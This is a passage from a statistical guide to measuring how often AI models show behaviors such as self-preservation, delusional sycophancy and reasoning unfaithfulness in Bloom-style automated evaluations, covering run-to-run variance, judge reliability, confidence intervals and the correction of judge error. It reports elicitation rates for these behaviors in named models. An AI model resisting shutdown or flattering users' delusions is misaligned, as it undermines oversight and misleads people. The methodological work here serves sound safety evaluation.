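| Understanding text and batch of ideas | No | Yes |
| Model updates between suites | Yes | Yes |
| The judge's general leniency | No | No |
| Choice of evaluator model | No | No |

### How large the components are

Differences in leniency between judges can add more variance to scores than differences between repeated answers to the same question. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models each answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation test, ten times. The same five models then judged all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance of a single score split into 0.634 from differences between questions, 0.076 from differences between answers to the same question, 0.339 from the judges' general leniency, and 0.564 from the remainder, which includes chance in the scoring.

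In a test with one answer per question and one judge, averaging over the 80 questions reduces three of these components to a combined (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564)/80 = 0.016. The remaining 0.339 does not shrink, because the same judge scores every answer, so it makes up about 95% of the variance of the average score. If a tester repeated the test with new questions but the same judge, the standard deviation would be √0.016 = 0.13. If the judge were also chosen at random each time, it would be √0.355 = 0.60. The judge's share may be different for an elicitation rate, because disagreement between judges affects the rate only when they disagree about whether a transcript reaches 7.

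Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, also varied the evaluator, which they call the auditor. They tested the safety of several models on eight Norwegian scenarios, running each combination of target model, auditor and judge ten times. For each role they report a partial eta squared, which is the variance due to that role divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. It was 0.52 for the target model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values have different denominators, so they don't have to add up to 1. The target model mattered most, as it should, but the auditor and judge had too much influence to leave out of a report. Half of the target models were versions with refusals removed, which could have exaggerated the target's effect, but the results were similar for the ordinary models alone.

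Gautam and colleagues also examined how quickly the average score settles as runs are added. For the ordinary models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the average of all ten runs, and the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The 0.9 understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten they were compared with. If the runs are independent, the average of nine would typically miss the long-run value by about (8.3/√0.9)/3 = 2.9 points, where √0.9 corrects for the single run being one of the ten. This estimate applies only to the eight scenarios, which Gautam and colleagues kept fixed because measuring the variation between sets of scenarios would have required far more runs than they could carry out.

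The variance components measured for one target model may not hold for another. A scenario with θ = 0.9 for one model may have θ = 0.2 for another. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, 4% to 18% of the variance in scores came from scenarios being harder for some models than for others.

### What Bloom's repeat experiments show

Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each and found that behavior presence scores varied most in scenarios whose average score was in the middle of the scale. They found the same pattern with ten base scenarios and five variants of each.

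The limits of the scale explain part of this pattern. Five scores can average 1.2 only if four are 1 and one is 2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45. Five scores that average 5.4 could be 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 0.55, or 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The scale therefore forces low spread near its ends but does not force high spread in the middle, which occurred because many of these scenarios brought out the behavior strongly in some runs and weakly in others. For a yes/no result, the rate alone determines the whole pattern, because the variance θ(1 − θ) is 0.25 at θ = 0.5 and only 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9.

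The evaluator, target model and judge started afresh in each run, so these experiments can't separate their contributions to the variation. Results for the variants would have differed by chance even if the changes in wording had no effect. Isolating the effect of wording would require subtracting the variance over repeats of one scenario from the variance over its variants, which Gupta and colleagues don't do.

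They also repeated three whole suites five times each, for delusional sycophancy, self-preservation and reasoning unfaithfulness (stated reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer). The self-preservation suite varied the most. Gupta and colleagues say this is because GPT-5, which was both judge and evaluator in that suite, scores less consistently than the Claude models, and because longer conversations vary more. But the suites also differed in the behavior, the target model and whether the setting was a conversation or a simulated environment, and three suites are too few to tell which of these differences was responsible.

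The first reason has some independent support, because GPT-5's scores also varied more when several judges repeatedly scored the same transcripts. But it may not explain the spread in elicitation rates. With new, independent scenarios, the variance of a rate is p(1 − p)/n, regardless of how much of the uncertainty comes from the judge. An inconsistent judge can increase that variance only by moving p closer to 0.5 or by being too strict throughout one suite and too lenient throughout another. If the five repetitions used the same scenarios, ordinary inconsistency would be enough to increase the spread in rates. It would increase the spread of average scores whether the scenarios were new or reused. Gupta and colleagues don't specify which scenarios the repetitions used, though Bloom generates new ones by default.

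A simpler explanation is that the rate for self-preservation was closer to 0.5 than the other two rates were. With 100 independent rollouts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 0.05 when the true rate is 0.5 and about 0.02 when the true rate is 0.05. Before looking for other causes, a tester should compare each suite's standard deviation with the binomial standard error at that suite's rate.

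Other tests provide some support for the second reason, conversation length. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measured how much AI agents' average scores varied over three runs of the same tasks. The median standard deviation was 1.2% on general tasks, and the spread was consistently larger on tasks with several turns of conversation with a simulated user. Anthropic also reports that when frontier models fail at long tasks, the failures tend to be incoherent rather than systematic. However, that finding concerns errors, and a model that resists shutdown may be acting consistently.

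Zhu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, but they compare variances measured on different scales. They found less variation between repeated conversations in MindEval, a test with ten-turn therapy sessions, than between repeated answers in MT-Bench, and suggest that randomness averages out over many turns. MindEval is scored from 1 to 5 and MT-Bench from 1 to 10, so MindEval's variances must be multiplied by (9/4)², or about 5.1, to be comparable. This raises GPT-5.2's variance between repeated sessions from 0.047 to 0.24, compared with 0.076 on MT-Bench. After the adjustment, four of the five models vary more on MindEval than on MT-Bench, and Llama 3.3 varies less.

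Length is therefore a plausible cause, but these tests also differ in their tasks and scoring. A better experiment would run the same self-preservation scenarios several times at each of two turn limits, with the same evaluator, target model and judge. Rescoring all of those same transcripts with a second judge would then show how much of the spread comes from GPT-5's scoring.

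## Reading the standard deviation over repeated suites

Bloom's error bars extend one standard deviation each way and show how far single suites spread around their mean. Readers usually want to know how far that mean may be from the true rate, which takes further calculation. The formulas below assume that every suite has new scenarios, because rerunning the same scenarios leaves out the differences between scenarios.

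### Standard deviation and standard error with three suites

If three suites of 100 rollouts have the same rates as the coin batches (0.25, 0.31 and 0.34), the standard deviation s of the rates is 0.046 and the standard error of their mean is s/√3 = 0.026. With thirty suites, s would probably still be around 0.046, because single suites would vary just as much, but the standard error would be 0.046/√30 = 0.008.

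A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors each way. That multiplier is too small here because s comes from only three values and may itself be far off. The correct multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of suites, and is 4.30:

95% half-width = 4.30 × s/√3 ≈ 2.5 s

In the example this is 0.11, so the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.41. A bar in Bloom's chart would have to be two and a half times as long to show a 95% interval of this kind.

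If the rates of single suites follow a normal distribution, the bar as drawn contains the true mean about 77% of the time and the next suite's rate only 52% of the time. The second figure is lower because the next suite adds its own chance error to the error in the mean. The usual 68% for one standard deviation applies to neither case, because it holds only when the true mean and standard deviation are known.

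Three suites also give only a rough estimate of how much suites vary. If σ is the true standard deviation across suites, the probability that s is smaller than cσ is 1 − e^(−c²) for three suites, so s is less than half of σ 22% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.52 s to 6.3 s, or from 0.024 to 0.29 when s = 0.046. With ten suites, it narrows to between 0.69 s and 1.8 s.

It's therefore risky to conclude from a shorter bar that one target model is more consistent than another. Even if two models have the same σ, one bar will be at least twice as long as the other in 40% of comparisons.

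### How much spread to expect from chance

For yes/no results, there is a better source of information about the spread than three rates. If the rollouts are independent, the rate itself determines it, through the binomial standard error. Some of the published Bloom rates show how much the expected bar changes from one result to the next:

| Target model and behavior | Published rate | Expected standard deviation of a suite of 100 |
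|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, delusional sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, self-preservation | 0.07 | 0.026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, self-preservation | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, self-preferential bias | 0.43 | 0.050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, self-preservation | 0.82 | 0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, delusional sycophancy | 0.88 | 0.032 |

Gupta and colleagues write that the variance of the elicitation rate is "generally low", and cite the mostly small error bars in this benchmark as an example. But many of the rates are close to 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is small and the bars would be short even if Bloom added no variation beyond chance. The largest value in the table, 0.05, also looks short on an axis from 0 to 1. At a rate of 0.02, the bars would be short even if suites varied twice as much as chance predicts, because the standard deviation would still be only 0.028.

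The ratio of s to the binomial standard error at the same rate is more informative. A ratio near 1 means the suites vary about as much as independent rollouts would. As explained above, this ratio is very noisy for a single target model, so the tester needs a way to combine results from several models.

### Testing for extra variation

For suites of n rollouts with rates p_i and mean rate p, the usual statistic is

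X² = sum over suites of n(p_i − p)²/(p(1 − p))

If all rollouts are independent and every suite has the same underlying probability, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom and its mean both equal the number of suites minus one. For three suites, the mean is 2, and X² exceeds 5.99 by chance only about 5% of the time.

For rates of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.34, the squared deviations add up to 0.0042, so X² = 100 × 0.0042/0.21 = 2.0, the average expected from chance alone. For rates of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, X² is 100 × 0.02/0.21 = 9.5. Chance alone would produce a larger value less than 1% of the time, so these suites probably differ in some way that affects whole suites.

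With one target model and three suites, the test detects suite-level shifts like those in the earlier example (a standard deviation of 0.05 around a rate of 0.5) only 22% of the time. An X² below 5.99 is therefore weak evidence that such shifts are absent.

The solution is to add up X² and the degrees of freedom over many target models. With 16 models and three suites each, the total has 32 degrees of freedom and a 5% limit of 46.2. If all 16 models had rates near 0.5 and the same shifts as before, the total would exceed the limit about 87% of the time. Bloom's benchmark has 64 combinations of model and behavior, so anyone with the rates from each suite could run this test with up to 128 degrees of freedom.

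The total X² divided by its degrees of freedom estimates how many times larger the variance is than chance predicts. If X² adds up to 48 over the 16 models, with 32 degrees of freedom, the ratio is 48/32 = 1.5. Chance alone would produce a ratio at least this large about 3% of the time. The standard deviations are then about √1.5 = 1.22 times the binomial ones.

The chi-squared approximation fails if a suite has only a few positive rollouts, and X² is undefined if no suite has any. A common rule is to require at least five expected positives and five expected negatives per suite. Below that, the tester can shuffle the positive rollouts randomly among a model's suites a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled X² is at least as large as the observed one. Adding X² across models also assumes that their suites are independent. If all the models face the same three sets of scenarios,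 one set that elicits the behavior unusually often raises every model's rate at once, which can make the total large.

The test is for suites that each use new scenarios. If three suites rerun the same 100 scenarios from the earlier half-and-half mixture, X² averages 0.72 instead of 2. This lower average doesn't mean the rate would be any more stable with new scenarios.

You can't tell from a high X² alone what caused it. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) treated each combination of subject and difficulty in MATH-500, a set of math problems, as a group of related problems. The standard formula for grouped data predicted that drawing whole groups would multiply the standard deviation by 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels the same in every draw, ordinary intervals worked again, which suggests that the extra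 variation came from changes in the mix rather than from some deeper resemblance among problems in a group. For Bloom, the first thing to check after a high X² is whether some suites contain more of one type of scenario. If so, keeping the mix the same across suites may remove the problem.

### The interval to report

If a test over many models shows no extra variation, the tester can treat the three suites as one sample of 300 rollouts and calculate the spread from the binomial formula instead of estimating it from three values. On average, the interval based on s is almost twice as wide as the one from pooled rollouts.

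The interval based on s also varies by chance. Thirty positives in 300 rollouts might split across three suites as 9, 10 and 11, which gives an interval of 0.075 to 0.125, or as 7, 10 and 13, which gives 0.025 to 0.175. Neither split is unusual for independent rollouts, so the difference in width is not a good reason to claim more or less precision.

For the pooled rollouts, the best simple choice is Wilson's interval. The simple 95% interval computes the standard error at the observed rate, but Wilson's contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. For 30 positives in 300, a true rate of 0.139 would have a standard error of 0.020, and 0.139 − 1.96 × 0.020 = 0.100, so 0.139 is the upper end. In general, with z = 1.96:

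Wilson's interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The two methods differ mainly at low and high rates:

| Positive rollouts out of 300 | Simple 95% interval | Wilson's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.004 to 0.036 | 0.009 to 0.043 |
| 30 | 0.066 to 0.134 | 0.071 to 0.139 |
| 150 | 0.443 to 0.557 | 0.444 to 0.556 |

If three suites produce no positive rollouts, s = 0 and a chart would show no error bar, but the 3/n rule still allows a true rate of up to about 1% here. The rule comes from setting the chance of no positives in 300 rollouts, (1 − p)^300, to 0.05. This gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% error on the upper side. Wilson's upper limit of 0.013 is higher because its interval is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% on that side. One positive rollout in 300 also rounds to a rate of 0.00, but its Wilson interval runs from 0.001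 to 0.019, so the report should give the count as well as the rate.

If the suites show extra variation, the pooled interval is too narrow. For suites at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, it would run from 0.25 to 0.35, which excludes two of the three suites. The safe alternative is to treat each suite as one observation and use the mean plus or minus 2.5 s. That gives 0.05 to 0.55, which accounts for the extra variation but is too wide to be very useful.

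A tester can narrow the interval by borrowing the amount of extra variation from other target models. If the variance between suites is 1.5 times what chance predicts across 16 models, the tester can multiply the binomial standard error by 1.22, the square root of 1.5. A model with 90 positives in 300 then has a standard error of 0.032 instead of 0.026 and an interval from 0.24 to 0.36. This assumes the model resembles the others. If its suites had rates of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the X² of 9.5 would be a reason to doubt that.

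A hierarchical model does something similar in one step. It assumes that each suite's probability comes from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and spread from the counts. The most common version for yes/no data is the beta-binomial model. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies models of this family to repeated tests of a single AI system. In one application, the units that vary are configurations, such as different prompt templates, but they could also be suites. With only three suites, though, the data barely constrain the spread, so the result depends heavily on the tester's prior assumptions or on data from other models.

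### Miller, Bowyer and NIST on intervals

The simple interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller considers this sufficient for any evaluation with many questions and sees no need for bootstrapping (estimating the error by drawing new samples from the data) unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. He recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score and reporting the number of questions.

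Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). For each of 100 known true rates between 0 and 1, they simulated 200 data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results, then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 results, the CLT-based 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapped intervals were also unreliable, while Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior performed well even in the smallest samples.

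The gap between 95% and 92.5% is modest, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works well with thousands of results. But they average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the simple interval's problems are concentrated near 0 and 1. Its lower end falls below 0 whenever the rate is under 1/(1 + n/z²), which is 0.037 for 100 rollouts and 0.013 for 300. For an elicitation rate of 0.4 from 300 rollouts, the choice of interval hardly matters. But rates near 0 are common for safety behaviors, and they are often the ones developers most want to publish. Wilson's interval is just as easy to compute, so there's little reason to use the simple one.

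According to the conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates, and should state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Bloom's chart captions state which of the two their bars show.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates two quantities that a single accuracy figure can represent. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the larger population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, the simple standard error over questions is valid for generalized accuracy but too large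 for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed. This supports Miller's formula for its intended purpose. An elicitation rate meant to hold for new scenarios corresponds to generalized accuracy, and a rate for one saved set of scenarios corresponds to benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, and treat the questions as a random sample. In their data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals than averaging did. It also requires more assumptions, some of which the tester can check. A statistics talk, *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, favors the same family of statistical models and calls Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic".

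The gain would probably be small for Bloom's published benchmark, because single runs of separate scenarios don't show how provocative each scenario was. The method suits Petri Bloom better, because the tester can run several target models on the same saved scenarios.

None of this guidance was written for elicitation rates. NIST opened its draft practices for automated benchmarks for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and the interpretation of results. Citing either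 document for an elicitation rate therefore extends it to a new case. This seems reasonable for intervals, since the arithmetic of yes/no results is the same.

### Variants and repeats as clusters

The pooled interval needs independent rollouts, and variants of one base scenario are not independent. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If m rollouts share a base scenario and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the rate is larger than for independent rollouts by a factor called the design effect:

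design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the half-and-half mixture, differences between scenarios account for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25. If all variants of a base scenario have the same probability of showing the behavior, ρ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. A Bloom suite with ten base scenarios in five variants each then has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.56. Its 50 rollouts estimate the elicitation rate about as precisely as 50/3.56 ≈ 14 independent ones.

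Writing more variants barely helps. Ten versions of each base scenario would give 100 rollouts, equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of versions would be equivalent to fewer than 16. The loss of precision is even greater if the suite has no positives. With 50 independent rollouts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the elicitation rate would be 6%. If variants always behaved exactly like their base scenario, the suite would have only ten independent observations, and the limit would be 26%.

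Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. With clusters of equal size, the tester subtracts the expected number of positives from each cluster's count, squares and sums the differences, takes the square root, and divides by the total number of rollouts. Suppose the ten base scenarios have 5, 5, 4, 5, 0, 0, 1, 0, 5 and 0 positives out of five. The rate is 0.50, so the expected number is 2.5 per scenario and the squared differences add up to 54.5. The clustered standard error is √54.5/50 = 0.15, compared with 0.07 from the binomial formula. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44.

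With as few as ten clusters, the clustered standard error is unreliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at every sample size. Qiu found similar problems in real data from a small math model tested on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school math question into a template with many variants. He compared sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten templates in ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the right value fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, which is similar in spirit to using a clustered standard error, raised that share only to 85%.

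Qiu obtained better results by estimating ρ from other questions. For 15 questions outside the test, the typical estimate was 0.74, so he widened the intervals by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8, and 93% of them contained the right value. Borrowing extra variation from other target models relies on the same idea, and this result is the best evidence that it can work. But the estimates came from the same model that Qiu then tested, and he warns that ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark. For coding tasks from the same software project, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the 129 systems he examined.

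Those low values also show that related test cases don't always behave alike. The value ρ = 0.64 comes from an invented mixture, so a tester shouldn't assume it for Bloom's variants. The real value may be much lower if small changes in a scenario often change the outcome, which a tester can check by looking at the pattern of positives within each base scenario.

Repeated runs of one scenario also form a cluster. If the tester runs 100 scenarios in three suites each, the design effect under the same mixture is 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.28, so the 300 rollouts give about as much information as 132 independent ones. Miller warns against computing one standard error over all the answers in such a design. The tester should instead average the runs of each scenario and compute the standard error from the 100 averages. A Petri Bloom user who has switched off the default averaging to apply the threshold to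 each run has to group the runs by scenario again before computing the standard error.

### Dividing a budget of 300 rollouts

The same arithmetic tells the tester how to spend a fixed number of rollouts. With N scenarios and K runs of each, the standard error is

√(variance between scenarios/N + variance within scenarios/(NK))

For the mixture, the two variances are 0.16 and 0.09, and 300 rollouts give:

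| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.029 |
| 150 | 2 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.044 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.054 |

For a fixed total number of runs, running each scenario once is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for prompts and responses. With T responses in total and M per prompt, the variance of the estimate is (M × variance between prompts + variance within prompts)/T, which is smallest at M = 1 if the variance between prompts is above zero. The derivation assumes that adding new prompts takes no extra resources.

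Messing compared three ways of dividing a budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot study. In the pilot, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, so the plan was to add questions first and try new wordings of the prompt only when the questions ran out.

Miller's advice to ask each question several times is for a test with a fixed number of questions. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. With Bloom, the tester can spend those extra rollouts on new scenarios instead.

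Repeats become worthwhile if scenarios take a lot of effort to prepare, for instance because a person has to review each one. Suppose preparing a scenario takes as much effort as c rollouts. For the same total effort, running each scenario twice gives a more precise estimate than running it once if (0.16 + 0.09/2)(c + 2) is less than (0.16 + 0.09)(c + 1), which requires c to be greater than about 3.6. Writing a scenario with a model probably takes much less effort than that, particularly if the rollout has many turns.

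The answer also depends on the variances within and between questions, which can differ between tests with the same average score. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. When reading small tables, the models were more consistent on each question but differed more from one question to the next. When judging logical arguments, the reverse was true. Repeats would therefore reduce the error less in the first task than in the second. To estimate the two variances for a new behavior, the tester can run a pilot of perhaps 30 scenarios, three times each. More elaborate schemes can then use the estimates to distribute the repeats unevenly. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to divide 1,100 outputs between coding tasks and repeats, and reduced the median width of their intervals by 30.6% compared with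 uniform random sampling.

The tester still has to decide how many suites to divide the 300 scenarios into. If rollouts are independent, it makes no difference to the pooled interval. If whole suites shift as in the earlier example, having more suites not only lowers the standard error of the overall rate but also allows a smaller multiplier:

| Suites | Rollouts per suite | Standard error | 95% multiplier | Half-width |
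|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.058 | – | – |
| 3 | 100 | 0.041 | 4.30 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.033 | 2.26 | 0.07 |

The half-widths assume that s equals its true value. A single suite gives no estimate of the shifts. Ten suites of 30 give an interval less than half as wide as three suites of 100, mostly because ten values give a much better estimate of s than three. Using ten suites requires seven more runs of the understanding and ideation stages, a small addition to the work of running 300 conversations.

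A model that writes 30 scenarios at a time may start every suite with the same obvious ideas, so that ten suites contain many near-identical scenarios. The tester should compare scenarios across suites before running them and treat close matches as variants of one base scenario.

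## Checking the judge and correcting for its errors

The intervals in the previous section don't account for errors that the judge makes in every suite, because those errors don't show up in the standard deviation. The tester therefore has to check the judge separately. The tester can easily measure consistency, which is whether the judge gives the same transcript the same score on every reading. Accuracy, which is whether the judge agrees with careful human readers, is more important to measure but takes more work.

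### Consistency

Gupta and colleagues had each of several judges score the same transcripts five times, using 50 transcripts from each of three suites. The Claude models' scores, especially Claude Sonnet 4's, almost never changed between repeats. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly for self-preservation and reasoning unfaithfulness, and they varied most on transcripts with high average scores.

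Any judge can make the same mistake every time, so consistent grades can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same grade all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Nine people also graded every answer and agreed closely with one another. The judges' grades had a correlation of only 0.28 (LLaMA) and 0.34 (Qwen) with the average human grade, and LLaMA's were 23 points higher on average. Both judges are old and weak, so we can infer little from these results about current judges.

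Random mistakes are easier to deal with, because the judge can read each transcript several times and the majority verdict can be used. Suppose each reading independently has a 10% chance of putting a transcript on the wrong side of the threshold. With one reading, 100 rollouts without the behavior produce about ten false alarms. With three readings, the majority has a 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 probability of being wrong, so the same rollouts produce about three.

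The extra readings are most useful for close calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, showed two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers of similar quality and asked 50 times which answer in each pair was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the pairs, but on eight pairs more than a fifth of its verdicts were in the minority. A majority vote needed 11 readings to match the 50-reading verdict 95% of the time. With Bloom, the tester could save the extra readings for transcripts that first score between 5 and 8, which covers both sides of the threshold.

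### Bloom's comparison with human scores

To test accuracy, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors, and had 11 models judge the same transcripts. They compared the scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scorers put the transcripts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Anthropic gives these values, among others:

| Judge | Rank correlation with human scores |
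|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the other developers' models. While developing Bloom, Gupta and colleagues revised the judge's prompts to fix mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they say this probably helped those two models. GPT-5 might have done better with prompts revised to fix its own mistakes. However, they finalized the prompts before scoring the 40 transcripts, so they didn't tune the prompts to those transcripts.

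Rank correlation doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong at a threshold of 7, even when the correlation is high. For example, suppose people score eight transcripts, one at each score from 1 to 8, and the judge scores each transcript two points higher. The order is identical, so the correlation is 1. But people score two transcripts at 7 or above and the judge scores four, which doubles the elicitation rate from 0.25 to 0.50.

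When Gupta and colleagues sorted the scores into low, medium and high groups, Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most often in the low and high groups. The few large disagreements showed no pattern, with some coming from very technical transcripts and others from borderline behavior. This comparison is more useful than the correlation because the high group starts at Bloom's threshold. A tester who repeats it should publish the number of transcripts for each combination of judge group and human group, so that readers can calculate the judge's error rates.

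Forty transcripts are too few to measure those rates well. If 20 of them show the behavior and the judge catches 18, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. Forty transcripts spread across 12 behaviors also leave only three or four for each, too few to tell whether the judge is worse at recognizing sabotage than sycophancy.

### How judge errors change the rate

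A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of rollouts with the behavior that it scores at or above the threshold. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of rollouts without the behavior that it also scores that high. If α is the true rate, the judge flags TPR × α of all rollouts correctly and FPR × (1 − α) wrongly, so

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.03, the measured rate is 0.03 when the true rate α is 0, and 0.90 when α is 1. The measured rate is too high when α is below 0.03/(0.03 + 0.10) = 0.23 and too low when α is above that. Differences between models also shrink to 87% of their real size, because the measured rate rises by only TPR − FPR = 0.87 as α goes from 0 to 1.

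False positives matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rollouts show the behavior, a true rate of 0.01. The judge flags 9 of those 10, but also about 30 of the other 990. The measured rate is then 0.039, almost four times the true rate, and about three in four flags are false. A person can discover this by reading only the 39 flagged transcripts.

Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.00 for delusional sycophancy means the judge flagged at most one of 300 rollouts, so its FPR on those transcripts was probably below 0.02. But a judge that never recognized sycophancy would also produce 0.00, so the more important check is to read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts. If a person reads 100 and finds no sycophancy, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of low-scoring transcripts that contain it.

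Error rates can also differ between target models, even if the judge is right equally often about each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is 80% accurate on both:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The other model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

With enough rollouts, the difference of 0.14 would be statistically significant, even though the models behave equally well. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case where two judges often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that error with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model.

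### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. People first label some transcripts, and the tester uses those labels to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. With m₁ labeled positives and m₀ labeled negatives, the standard error is

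√[rate(1 − rate)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge flags 36 of 300 rollouts, a rate of 0.12. In a separate labeled set, it caught 45 of 50 positives (TPR 0.90) and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 negatives (FPR 0.03). The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 0.103. The three terms under the square root are 0.000352, 0.000234 and 0.000019, so the standard error is 0.0246/0.87 = 0.028. The uncorrected rate has a smaller standard error, 0.019, but it doesn't account for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, which gives 0.04 to 0.16 here.

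The FPR contributes much more to the uncertainty than the TPR does, because most rollouts don't show the behavior. So when the elicitation rate is low, it's better to label extra negatives than extra positives. Running more rollouts has a limited effect because it doesn't improve the estimates of TPR and FPR. Even with infinitely many rollouts, the standard error would still be 0.018.

If the measured rate is below the estimated FPR, the corrected rate is negative. For example, a measured rate of 0.02 gives (0.02 − 0.03)/0.87 = −0.011. In that case, the tester should report 0 with an interval. Three false alarms in 100 are compatible with an FPR from 0.01 to 0.08, so the judge's true FPR may well be lower than the estimate.

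In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a judge that had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives nearly canceled out. The correction depends on the judge having the same error rates on the labeled set as on the test set, which was the case in these simulations.

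### When the correction fails

*Remembering More, Risking More* shows what happens when the error rates differ. The 2026 study tests whether stored memories make AI agents less safe. A person checked the judge's verdicts on 855 answers that agents gave without memories and 855 that they gave with them. The counts in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) make it possible to calculate both error rates and then try the correction:

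| | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers according to the person | 83 (0.10) | 177 (0.21) |
| Unsafe answers according to the judge | 114 (0.13) | 287 (0.34) |
| Judge's TPR | 79/83 = 0.95 | 175/177 = 0.99 |
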